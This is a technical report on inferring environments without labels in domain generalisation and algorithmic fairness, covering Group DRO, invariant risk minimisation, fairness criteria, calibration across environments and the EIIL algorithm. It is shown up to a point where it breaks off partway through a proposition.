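# Inferring environments without labels, and the analogy between domain generalisation and algorithmic fairness

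## Environments, groups and the failures that averages hide

Domain generalisation is the study of how to train machine learning models for data from new sources, such as X-rays from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether a model's predictions treat groups of people acceptably, for example people of different sex or race. In both fields, a model can be accurate on average and still fail badly on one part of the data. The remedies are also similar, since they require some statistic, such as an error rate, to stay equal or stay good across parts of the data. Most of these remedies need a record of which part each example belongs to. Often no such record exists, so some researchers try to infer the parts from the data.

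The usual illustration is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that about 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and about 95% of the landbirds over land. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that, of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water, and only 56 waterbirds on land.

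In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) trained a network in the ordinary way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but 60.3% on waterbirds on land. This group has little effect on the average because the convention for this dataset weights each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data, and the 56 training images of waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training set. A model that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose about 1.2 points of average accuracy.

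Training accuracy did not reveal the failure either. In the original experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, the ordinary model classified all 56 of those training images correctly but only 60.0% of new images of the same kind. It had fitted the rare examples without learning anything from them that generalised well.

### Environments and groups

"Ordinary training" here means empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is.

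A group is a part of the population on which one measures performance separately. An attribute can define it (men, women) or an attribute together with the label (blond men, waterbirds on land). A protected group is one that law or ethics singles out, such as a group defined by sex or race. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model serves least well:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf 1[f(x)=y]$$

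where $D_g$ is the set of test examples in group $g$ and the sum counts the correct predictions. It is a blunt measure. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark of 20 methods on 12 datasets, found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision (precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are right), so a method that gains on the first can lose on the second.

An environment is a part of the data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as one hospital's records or the photographs taken in one country. Creager and colleagues use "environment", "domain" and "group" interchangeably, which is harmless for many purposes. The distinction matters for methods that compare the relation between input and label across parts of the data, because each part must contain both labels. Every example in the group "waterbirds on land" has the same label,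 so that group has no such relation to compare.

Comparing environments can expose which relations are stable. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use the example of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows have green pasture behind them, so a model can do well by treating green landscapes as cows, but it then fails on a cow photographed on a beach. Suppose pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cow and pasture then depends on where the pictures came from. This makes background a spurious feature, meaning one whose relation to the label changes between environments. The shape of the animal is an invariant feature, because its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. Which features appear invariant depends on the choice of environments. If pasture had appeared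 in 80% of the cow pictures from both countries, it would have looked as stable as shape.

This also happens in real data. *Mind the GAP* (2024) cites findings that labels on chest X-rays correlate with the patient's age, the scanning position and even the font of the text on the image. These correlations may not hold at another hospital.

Domain generalisation and algorithmic fairness have different goals. Domain generalisation seeks low error in environments that were absent from training. Arjovsky and colleagues write this goal as making the largest risk $\max_{e\in\mathcal E_{\text{all}}}R^e(f)$ small, where $R^e(f)$ is the expected loss of model $f$ in environment $e$ and $\mathcal E_{\text{all}}$ includes unobserved environments. Fairness concerns groups that are already present, and whether the model would also work in another country is a separate question. *Fairness and Robustness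 in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) describes the goal of fairness as predictions that are as close as possible to the true labels while being fair with respect to a sensitive attribute.

### Minimising the largest loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) goes at the worst group directly. In the version of Sagawa and colleagues, training solves

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

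Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $\hat P_g$ is the set of training examples in group $g$. The expectation is the average loss within one group. The maximum selects the group with the highest average loss, and training minimises that average. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when examples from the group have high loss, and scales each model update by the weight of the example's group. The algorithm needs group labels for the training data but not for prediction.

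Group DRO does little when applied naively to a large neural network. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so the maximum group loss is as close to zero as the average. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Group DRO with default settings scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ERM. The methods separated only when the researchers added a strong penalty on large parameters, which stopped the network from fitting every example. Group DRO then scored 86.7% and ERM 37.8%. With the same penalty on Waterbirds, the scores were 84.6% and 21.3%. The penalty made ERM worse on the rare groups because a model that can no longer fit every example must fit some of them poorly, and fitting a small group poorly raises the average loss least.

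### Equalising a relation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, has a different target. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{\text{tr}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } e\in\mathcal E_{\text{tr}}$$

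The sum is the total loss over the training environments $\mathcal E_{\text{tr}}$, much as in ERM. The condition after it does the new work: one and the same classifier must be the best possible classifier on top of $\Phi$ in every environment separately. For the common loss functions the best classifier is the expected label given the features, so the condition amounts to

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h,\,e]=\mathbb E[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h,\,e']$$

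for every pair of environments and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. This is the invariance constraint. A representation that maps every input to the same value satisfies it whenever the average label is the same everywhere, which is why the objective also has to include the loss.

The constraint contains an optimisation problem for each environment and is very hard to enforce as it stands. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

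$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Now $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. The gradient measures how quickly the loss in environment $e$ would change if we scaled all the outputs by a common factor. If scaling would reduce the loss in an environment, the model is not optimal there and the penalty is positive. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and at $\lambda=0$ the objective reduces to ordinary training on the sum of the environments' losses.

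This test is much weaker than the constraint it replaces, because it checks only one way of improving the classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a model that always outputs zero incurs no penalty even where it is not invariant, and they rely on the loss term to rule it out. Their proof that invariance across the training environments carries over to unseen ones covers only linear models.

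A small example from the same paper shows how far apart the two methods are. Let $X_1$ cause $Y$ and let $Y$ cause $X_2$:

$$X_1\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+\mathcal N(0,1)$$

The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$ in two training environments, one with $\sigma^2=10$ and one with $\sigma^2=20$. The best linear prediction from both variables is $(X_1+\sigma^2X_2)/(\sigma^2+1)$, so the weight on $X_2$ is 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second. This change in weight marks the relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ as spurious. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ in both environments, and this is the solution IRM is designed to find.

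Group DRO treats the two environments as groups and minimises the larger loss. Its solution is $(X_1+20X_2)/21$, with a worst squared error of about 0.95, compared with 20 for the invariant predictor. The error is 21 times smaller because Group DRO relies on $X_2$. If a new environment fixes $X_2$ at one million, the Group DRO prediction is off by roughly 950,000, while the invariant predictor does exactly as well as before. Group DRO minimises the maximum loss over the groups it has, whereas IRM equalises the relation between features and label across environments, even when this means a much higher loss.

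### Three fairness criteria

Fairness research has its own list of quantities to hold equal across groups. Here $A$ is the group, $Y$ is the true label (0 or 1), $S$ is the model's score and $\hat Y$ is the yes-or-no prediction based on that score.

Sufficiency holds when a given score means the same probability of the label in every group:

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,A=a)=P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,A=b)\quad\text{for all } s$$

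If a toxicity filter gives two comments a score of 0.7, they should be equally likely to be toxic, whichever groups they are about. The sufficiency gap measures departures from this as the average difference between two groups in the probability of the label at the same score.

Separation, also known as equalised odds, holds when predictions do not depend on the group among people with the same true label:

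$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,A=b)\quad\text{for } y=0,1$$

This means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Independence, or demographic parity, drops the condition on the true label:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b)$$

A perfect classifier can satisfy some of these criteria and violate others. Adragna and colleagues report that annotators labelled about 28% of the comments about Black people in one large collection as toxic, against about 11% of comments overall. A filter that reproduced every label without error would satisfy sufficiency and separation but violate independence, because it would flag comments about Black people far more often. Whether that is a fault in the filter or in independence as a criterion depends partly on how much one trusts the labels. The same paper cites evidence that annotators' toxicity judgements are themselves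 biased against some demographic groups, and a criterion that conditions on $Y$ inherits any errors in $Y$.

### The recurring datasets

Much of the experimental evidence comes from four datasets, of which Coloured MNIST is the most artificial. Arjovsky and colleagues took images of handwritten digits, gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, and then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green so that colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% at test. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, but is usually wrong at test. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, while IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A model that used shape perfectly and ignored colour would score 75%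 on both.

The Waterbirds validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, which is possible only because the researchers constructed the images.

CelebA has 162,770 training photographs. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Blond men are the smallest of the four groups, with 1,387 training images and 180 test images. The group is so small that ERM's worst-group accuracy has a standard deviation of nearly four points in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues.

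CivilComments contains about 450,000 comments from news sites, labelled for toxicity and for the identities they mention. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of crossing eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black, white) with the toxicity label to get 16 groups. The identities are those of the people a comment is about, not its author, so the dataset provides limited evidence about how users are treated.

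The comparison by Jo and colleagues gives a recent picture of the last three (accuracy in per cent):

| Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 62.6 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 47.7 | 92.6 | 89.3 |
| CivilComments | 92.1 | 58.6 | 89.9 | 69.0 |

Group DRO lowers average accuracy by two to five points. It recovers most of the worst group's lost accuracy on the image datasets, but much less on the comments. Waterbirds is no longer hard for current methods. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy above 90% for a vision-language model, even when the training images contained no birds on the "wrong" background.

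### Why the labels are missing

Group DRO needs a group label on every training example and IRM needs an environment label, but hospitals, firms and websites seldom have these labels in usable form. Annotation costs money, privacy rules and other laws restrict what organisations may record about people, and Creager and colleagues add that sensitive attributes can be hard to define. Even when a medical image comes with its device, department and hospital recorded, it may be unclear which of these should divide the data. Researchers also remove such information themselves. The researchers who built MNIST shuffled digits from different writers so that training and test data would match, which erased the record of what stays stable from one writer to the next.

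Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that human labels may also be unsuitable, because annotators bring their own biases and people may be unable to see the patterns that mislead a network. A common compromise is to leave the training data without group labels and label only a small held-out validation set, which researchers use to choose a method's settings.

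Approximate group labels can provide much of the benefit of true ones. Sagawa and colleagues reran Group DRO on CelebA, replacing the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true labels and 37.8% with ERM. But choosing lipstick as a substitute required someone to suspect that gender mattered. Environment inference is for cases where nobody knows what to suspect, and it usually divides the data according to the behaviour of a first model, called the reference model.

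## The analogy: what each field holds equal across groups

Once the data are divided into groups, one still has to choose what to compare across them. Creager and colleagues pointed out that domain generalisation and fairness had arrived at much the same list of choices. They first circulated the comparison in 2020 as *Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and Domain Generalization*, an early version of their paper on environment inference. In both fields, a method computes a statistic separately for each value of a variable $e$, which is the environment in domain generalisation and the protected group in fairness. It then trains the model to make the statistic match across these values, or to make the worst result as good as possible.

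| Statistic | Domain generalisation | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss $\mathbb E[\ell\mid e]$, equal for all $e$ | Risk extrapolation | Fairness risk measures |
| Largest average loss $\max_e\mathbb E[\ell\mid e]$, as small as possible | Group DRO | Minimax fairness |
| Label given the representation, $\mathbb E[Y\mid\Phi(X),e]$, equal for all $e$ | IRM | Sufficiency |
| Prediction given the label, $\mathbb E[\hat Y\mid Y,e]$, equal for all $e$ | Conditional adversarial training | Separation |

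Creager and colleagues left the fairness cell beside Group DRO blank, and this report fills it with minimax fairness. Their table also has rows for methods that don't use $e$ and for multicalibration, which requires accurate probabilities in a very large family of overlapping groups.

Researchers in the two fields choose from this list for different reasons. In domain generalisation, they equalise a statistic because they expect this to lower the error on new data. In algorithmic fairness, they equalise it because they regard the equality as fair treatment in the case at hand. Where the two fields share a row, they can use the same algorithm, but a result that succeeds by one field's standard may not succeed by the other's.

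### Equal losses and the worst loss

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, call a predictor perfectly fair when every group has the same average loss. If the loss simply counts mistakes, this means equal error rates. Nobody can guarantee exact equality from a finite sample, so they minimise

$$L(f)+\lambda\,\mathcal D\big(L_1(f),\dots,L_m(f)\big)$$

where $L(f)$ is the overall loss, $L_1,\dots,L_m$ are the groups' losses and $\mathcal D$ measures their spread, for example by the standard deviation. Researchers are still developing this idea: *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) also penalises the deviation of each group's loss from the average.

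Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, reached nearly the same formula from the other side, adding the variance of the environments' losses to the training objective. A second version of their method minimises

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\ \sum_{e=1}^m\lambda_eR^e(\theta)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR^e(\theta)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^mR^e(\theta)$$

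With $\lambda_{\min}=0$, this is Group DRO. As $\lambda_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity, it forces the losses to be equal. The first two rows of the table therefore correspond to the two ends of the range of $\lambda_{\min}$.

Moving along that scale can reward a model for doing worse in the environment where it does better. With two environments and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the objective is twice the larger loss minus the smaller one. Losses of 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.5. If the smaller loss rises to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the objective falls to 0.4. This can be useful in domain generalisation. On Coloured MNIST, a model that relies on colour has different losses in the two training environments, and pressure to equalise them pushes it towards using shape. But a hospital would struggle to defend making predictions worse for one group of patients when no other group gains. *Minimax Pareto Fairness*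 (2020) argues that healthcare models should come as close to equality as possible without unnecessary harm, and leaves policymakers to decide whether to degrade predictions further to make them exactly equal.

Comparing losses also does not distinguish a group the model serves badly from one that is hard to predict. If a disease is less predictable in older patients, equal loss requires worse predictions for younger ones. Krueger and colleagues concede that IRM has the advantage when some environments are intrinsically noisier, because it compares how the features relate to the label rather than the size of the errors.

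### Why the invariance constraint is sufficiency

The closest match in the table is in the third row. Suppose the representation is a single number, the score $S=\Phi(X)$, and the label $Y$ is 0 or 1. The best output at a score $s$ is then $p_e=P(Y=1\mid S=s,e)$, because an output of $q$ has expected squared error $p_e(1-q)^2+(1-p_e)q^2$, which is smallest at $q=p_e$. One classifier can be the best in every environment, as IRM requires, only if

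$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,e)=P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,e')$$

If $e$ is the protected group, this equation is the definition of sufficiency.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested this reading in their paper's closing dialogue. They wrote that if each group is an environment, an invariant predictor is one for which the best way to treat people with similar relevant features is the same in every group. They did not say which fairness criterion this was.

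If the label probability given the full representation is the same in every group, the best classifier outputs that probability, and its output satisfies sufficiency. The converse fails when the representation has many dimensions, because differences between groups can cancel. Suppose two kinds of applicant, equally common in both groups, all receive a score of 0.5. In group A the first kind repays 70% of the time and the second 30%, while in group B the rates are reversed. Applicants with a score of 0.5 then repay 50% of the time in both groups, even though each kind's repayment rate differs between the groups.

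The match is also looser for the penalty that people train with. Creager and colleagues state that with a one-dimensional score the IRMv1 penalty minimises the sufficiency gap. The penalty does favour a smaller gap, but it can be zero while the gap is large. For squared error, the penalty in each group is zero whenever the average of $S(S-Y)$ is zero, which is a single condition on the whole group rather than one for each score. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people score 0.8 and half score 0.4. The shares with $Y=1$ at those scores are 80% and 40% in the first group, and 70% and 60% in the second. The penalty is zero in both groups, because in the second $0.8\times0.1$ and $0.4\times(-0.2)$ cancel. Yet the shares differ between the groups by 10 percentage points at the higher score and 20 at the lower.

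### How near ordinary training already comes

If invariance training gives sufficiency, it matters how much sufficiency ordinary training gives for free. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that it often gives a good deal. They compare a score $f(X)$ with the best possible predictor that sees both the features and the group, $f^B(x,a)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x,A=a]$. Let $\mathcal L(f)$ be the loss of the score and $\mathcal L^*$ the loss of $f^B$. Then

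$$\text{sufficiency gap}\ \le\ 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal L(f)-\mathcal L^*}{\kappa}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the loss function and equals 1 for squared error. They measure the gap as the average distance between the label rate at a given score in a person's own group and the rate at that score overall. The same bound holds for departures from calibration, a slightly stronger requirement under which a score of 0.7 has to mean 70% in each group.

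For squared error, the excess loss $\mathcal L(f)-\mathcal L^*$ is the average of $(f-f^B)^2$. A group's calibration error at a given score is the average of $f-f^B$ over the people in that group with that score. If the excess loss is small, $f$ is close to $f^B$ for nearly everyone, so this average cannot be large for many of these sets of people.

Liu and colleagues split the excess loss into three parts, and each has to be small:

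- the loss from having too few training examples;
- the loss from a class of models too simple to fit the data;
- the loss from not knowing the group, which is small if the features largely reveal it or if it adds little to them.

More data cannot remove the third part. Suppose two equally common groups have identical features, but the label is positive for 30% of one and 70% of the other. The best available score is 0.5 for everyone, which is off by 20 percentage points in each group.

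The guarantee is also weaker for small groups. The bound for a group that makes up a share $\pi$ of the population is $2\sqrt{(\mathcal L(f)-\mathcal L^*)/(\pi\kappa)}$. With squared error and an excess loss of 0.0001, the overall gap is at most 0.04, but the bound for a group that is 1% of the population is 0.2.

Liu and colleagues tested this on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They fitted an ordinary logistic regression and split its scores into ten bands. The confidence intervals for men and women overlapped in every band, as did those for the racial groups, even when the model did not use the group attribute. With more training data, the sufficiency gap shrank, while the separation gap stayed well above zero. Overlapping intervals are a lenient test, but the trend with sample size fits the theory.

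Creager and colleagues' claim that these results do not extend to neural networks, because the theory assumes a convex loss, seems too strong. The loss need only be convex in the prediction, as cross-entropy is for any kind of model, and the bound holds for any score, however it is obtained. But the theorem does not guarantee that training a network will bring the excess loss close to zero.

If ordinary training nearly satisfies sufficiency, invariance training may have little to add, which is a problem for the analogy. In Coloured MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour has a sufficiency gap of just 0.1 between the two training environments, by Creager and colleagues' calculation, yet it is usually wrong at test. Someone concerned only with fairness between those two groups would find little to correct, but domain generalisation also requires accuracy in a new environment, which near-sufficiency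 in training did not ensure. For fairness, then, invariance training has most to offer small groups, for which the bound is loose, and cases where the relation between group and label may change after deployment.

### Calibration in every environment

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, asked when equality across training environments carries over to new ones. Their example is a classifier that gives a set of patients a 0.9 probability of illness. In one hospital 85% of such patients are ill, and in another 95%. If the two hospitals contribute equally, the score looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. The difference between the hospitals suggests that the classifier uses something specific to each one, such as marks that technicians leave on X-rays.

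They show that calibration in every environment is another form of invariance. A classifier that is calibrated in every environment is invariant by definition, since a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability of the positive label in each one. Conversely, if a score $s$ means the same probability $g(s)$ in every environment, replacing $s$ with $g(s)$ produces a calibrated classifier whose squared error is no higher in any environment. A constant prediction can satisfy this condition, as it can IRM's constraint, so training still has to include the ordinary loss.

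The main theorem of Wald and colleagues concerns linear classifiers on normally distributed features. Suppose $d$ of the features are spurious, meaning that their distribution given the label changes between environments. Barring exceptional coincidences among the environments, a classifier that is calibrated in more than $2d$ of them must give all the spurious features zero weight, and it is then calibrated in every other environment of this kind. The theorem needs more environments than fairness data usually offer. With two groups, such as men and women, it does not rule out even one spurious feature, because that requires at least three environments. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues describe it as motivation for their method, not as a full justification.

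In practice they add a penalty for miscalibration in each environment. On Coloured MNIST they trained 300 models with various methods and settings. The average calibration error in the training environments had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the test environment, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. They also tried the method on real data, starting from ordinary models (accuracy in per cent):

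| Dataset and measure | Original model | One calibration curve for pooled data | Penalty in each environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, worst unseen region | 32.6 | 33.1 | 44.2 |
| Tumour images, unseen hospital | 66.7 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| CivilComments, average group accuracy | 63.7 | 77.0 | 80.4 |

The method in the middle column ignores the environments and applies a single non-decreasing curve to all the scores. This never reverses the order of two comments, and mainly changes which ones score above 50%. On CivilComments it gave about four-fifths of the improvement, so the dataset closest to fairness offers the least evidence that agreement between groups helped. On the satellite images the single curve did almost nothing, and the gain came from training with the penalty in each region.

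### The choice of row matters

The last row of the table fixes the label and compares predictions. Conditional adversarial training does this with a second network, which is trained to predict the environment from the representation among examples with the same label. The main model learns a representation that makes this prediction fail. If it succeeds, $P(h\mid y,e)$, the distribution of the representation given the label, is the same in every environment. IRM equalises the reverse quantity, the label given $h$. These two goals conflict when the label is more common in one group than in another.

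Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and each person's score is either high or low. In both groups the label is positive for 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers, so sufficiency holds exactly. Half of group A scores high, but only a quarter of group B does. The model predicts "positive" for all high scorers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers (truly positive) | 50 (40) | 25 (20) |
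| Low scorers (truly positive) | 50 (10) | 75 (15) |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True-positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 20/35 = 57% |
| False-positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 5/65 = 8% |

The two groups have equal error rates, so the model also meets the equal-loss criterion. But it misses 43% of people in group B whose true label is positive, compared with 20% in group A. If a positive prediction brings a loan or a medical referral, group B has a serious complaint about this difference, which the other three rows do not show.

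Equalising the true-positive and false-positive rates is possible only by sacrificing accuracy and sufficiency. The most accurate way to do it is to predict "negative" for about a quarter of group A's high scorers, chosen at random, and "positive" for a random 8% of group B's low scorers. Both groups then have a true-positive rate of 61% and a false-positive rate of 15%. Accuracy falls to 73% in group A and 76% in group B. A positive prediction is right 80% of the time in group A but 68% in group B, so sufficiency no longer holds.

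Bayes' rule shows that no cleverer score would escape the conflict:

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid s,e)}{P(Y=0\mid s,e)}=\frac{P(s\mid Y=1,e)}{P(s\mid Y=0,e)}\times\frac{P(Y=1\mid e)}{P(Y=0\mid e)}$$

Sufficiency makes the left side equal across groups, and separation, applied to the score, makes the first factor on the right equal. The second factor must then be equal too, so the label is equally common in every group. The only exception is a score that predicts the label perfectly, because its ratios are zero or infinite.

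Liu and colleagues quantify the conflict. For the predictor $f^B$, the separation gap (the average distance between a group's mean score and the overall mean score among people with the same label) is at least $C\cdot Q$, where $Q$ is the average distance of the groups' positive rates from the overall rate and $C$ is the share of the label's variance that remains unpredictable. If the score in the example captures all the information the features carry about the label, $Q$ is 0.075, $C$ is about 0.65, and the gap equals the bound, 0.049. As a model's loss approaches the best possible, the lower bound on its separation gap approaches $C\cdot Q$.

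Liu and colleagues recall a well-known dispute of this kind. Journalists at ProPublica found that a widely used score for predicting reoffending had different false-positive rates for black and white defendants. The company behind the score replied that it was calibrated by race. These statements can both be true if recorded reoffending rates differ between the groups. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an adequate fairness criterion only where we would expect unconstrained machine learning to be fair anyway.

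Leaving out the true label altogether gives independence. Early work on fair representations borrowed this approach from domain adaptation, in which a model adjusts to unlabelled data from a new source. Arjovsky and colleagues describe two environments in which half and nine-tenths of the labels are positive. A model with matched representations must predict "positive" equally often in both. If it does so half the time, at least 40% of its predictions in the second environment are wrong. (They give 20% as the highest possible accuracy there, but the arithmetic allows 60%.)

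### From invariance to fairness in five premises

The hope behind environment inference is that the third row can serve both fields even when nobody has recorded $e$. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, gives the central idea: standard training tends to learn spurious features, and one can use this tendency to search for partitions that expose them. The full argument from there to fairness needs five premises:

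1. The worst group suffers because the model uses a feature whose relation to the label differs between groups.
2. One can find a partition of the data that exposes this feature without having group labels.
3. Training for invariance across that partition removes the model's reliance on the feature.
4. Removing that reliance raises worst-group accuracy.
5. The equality obtained is the one that fairness asks for.

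If the first four premises are true, worst-group accuracy improves. The fifth is independent of that improvement. In the example of groups A and B, accuracy was the same in both groups, and the model still failed separation. The premises also involve up to three ways of dividing the same people. Training equalises a relation across inferred environments, worst-group accuracy often concerns groups defined partly by the label, and fairness concerns protected groups. Equality across one division need not hold across another.

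## Finding the partition that most violates invariance

The argument from invariance to fairness requires a partition of the data that exposes the spurious feature, and usually nobody has recorded one. Creager and colleagues infer one with a method called Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL). While IRM searches for a model with a low penalty across given environments, EIIL takes a model as given and searches for the two environments that make its IRM penalty as high as possible. IRM or Group DRO then trains a new model on those environments.

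This method works only if the given model relies on a feature that the new model should ignore. If a bird classifier relies on the background, its predictions should be most inconsistent when the photographs are split into birds on their usual background and birds on the other one. A new model that has to behave consistently across that split must rely on something other than the background.

### The algorithm

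EIIL starts with a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, normally the result of ordinary training, and freezes it. Each training example $i$ then gets a number $q_i$ between 0 and 1, the probability that it belongs to environment 1. The search looks for

$$q^*=\arg\max_{q}\ \sum_{e\in\{1,2\}}\left\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\cdot\tilde\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\right\|$$

where $q_i(1)=q_i$, $q_i(2)=1-q_i$ and $N$ is the number of training examples. The inner sum is the loss in environment $e$, with each example counted according to its probability of being there. The gradient is the one in the IRMv1 penalty. IRMv1's other term, the loss itself, is absent because the aim is to violate invariance as much as possible, whatever the loss.

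There are $2^N$ ways to divide $N$ examples into two labelled environments, far too many to try. Probabilities make the objective differentiable, so gradient ascent can do the search:

```
train the reference model by ERM and freeze it
compute its output for every training example, once
set every q_i to a random value between 0 and 1
repeat for a fixed number of steps:
    compute the penalty of the two soft environments
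    change all the q_i slightly in the direction that raises it
put example i in environment 1 with probability q_i, otherwise in 2
train a new model from scratch on these environments (IRM or Group DRO)
```

The search takes little compute because it needs only the stored outputs and the labels. On Coloured MNIST, ten runs of the whole procedure took 6.6 minutes, compared with 2.2 minutes for IRM. On Waterbirds, where training the final model takes almost five hours, the extra steps added 0.4% to the time. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the model and updating the environments, but found no benefit. Alternating would also have been awkward, because the model would have to be invariant across every partition the search passed through.

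The last step can use other training methods. Creager reports that Ahmed and colleagues later combined the inferred environments with a penalty close to the separation criterion, on a task similar to Waterbirds.

### Which partition wins

For a yes-or-no classifier, one can work out which partition the objective favours. Let $s_i$ be the model's output for example $i$, positive if the model predicts label 1, and let $p_i$ be the corresponding probability. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative of one example's loss with respect to $w$ is

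$$g_i=s_i\,(p_i-y_i)$$

This is negative if the prediction is right and positive if it is wrong. Scaling the outputs up makes the model more confident, which lowers the loss on examples it gets right and raises it on examples it gets wrong. The objective is therefore

$$\frac1N\Big|\sum_i q_i\,g_i\Big|+\frac1N\Big|\sum_i(1-q_i)\,g_i\Big|\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_i|g_i|$$

In an environment that contains both right and wrong predictions, positive and negative terms partly cancel. If the reference model gets some examples right and others wrong, reaching the upper limit requires putting all the mistakes in one environment and all the correct predictions in the other. Listing the training examples that the reference model got wrong therefore gives the same partition as thousands of steps of gradient ascent.

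Creager and colleagues describe the search as splitting examples by error when the reference model is very confident, but the formula gives the same split at any level of confidence, as long as the search runs to completion. This result explains why Pezeshki and colleagues could treat earlier environment-discovery methods as a family that divides examples by training error.

IRM averages the loss within each environment, so a small environment counts as much as a large one. The search divides by $N$ instead. If it averaged within each environment, it could often get a higher penalty by isolating the one example with the most extreme derivative.

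### Coloured MNIST and Proposition 1

Consider a reference model that looks only at colour. Among images in the colour that usually goes with label 1, the share with label 1 is 0.8 in one of the environments supplied with Coloured MNIST and 0.9 in the other. For the other colour, the shares are 0.2 and 0.1. Each colour accounts for half the images, so the sufficiency gap is

$$\tfrac12\big(|0.8-0.9|+|0.2-0.1|\big)=0.1$$

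(The published calculation has a minus sign between the two terms, which would make the gap zero. This is a misprint.)

Splitting the pooled 50,000 images by whether colour and label agree gives one part with about 42,500 images where they agree and another with 7,500 where they do not. In the first part, every image in the colour for label 1 has label 1, and no image in the other colour does. In the second part, this is reversed. The proportion of images with label 1 therefore differs by 1 between the parts for both colours, so the gap is 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities.

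Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both parts, whether or not colour does, because an image's colour depends only on its label and chance. Across this partition, shape satisfies the invariance constraint and colour violates it as much as possible.

Creager and colleagues generalise the example in their Proposition 1. Suppose the data contain a binary spurious feature $z$ as well as valuable features $v$. The proposition has two halves:

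- If the environments are "$y$ equals $z$" and "$y$ differs from $z$", a model that predicts from $z$ alone has the largest possible sufficiency gap.
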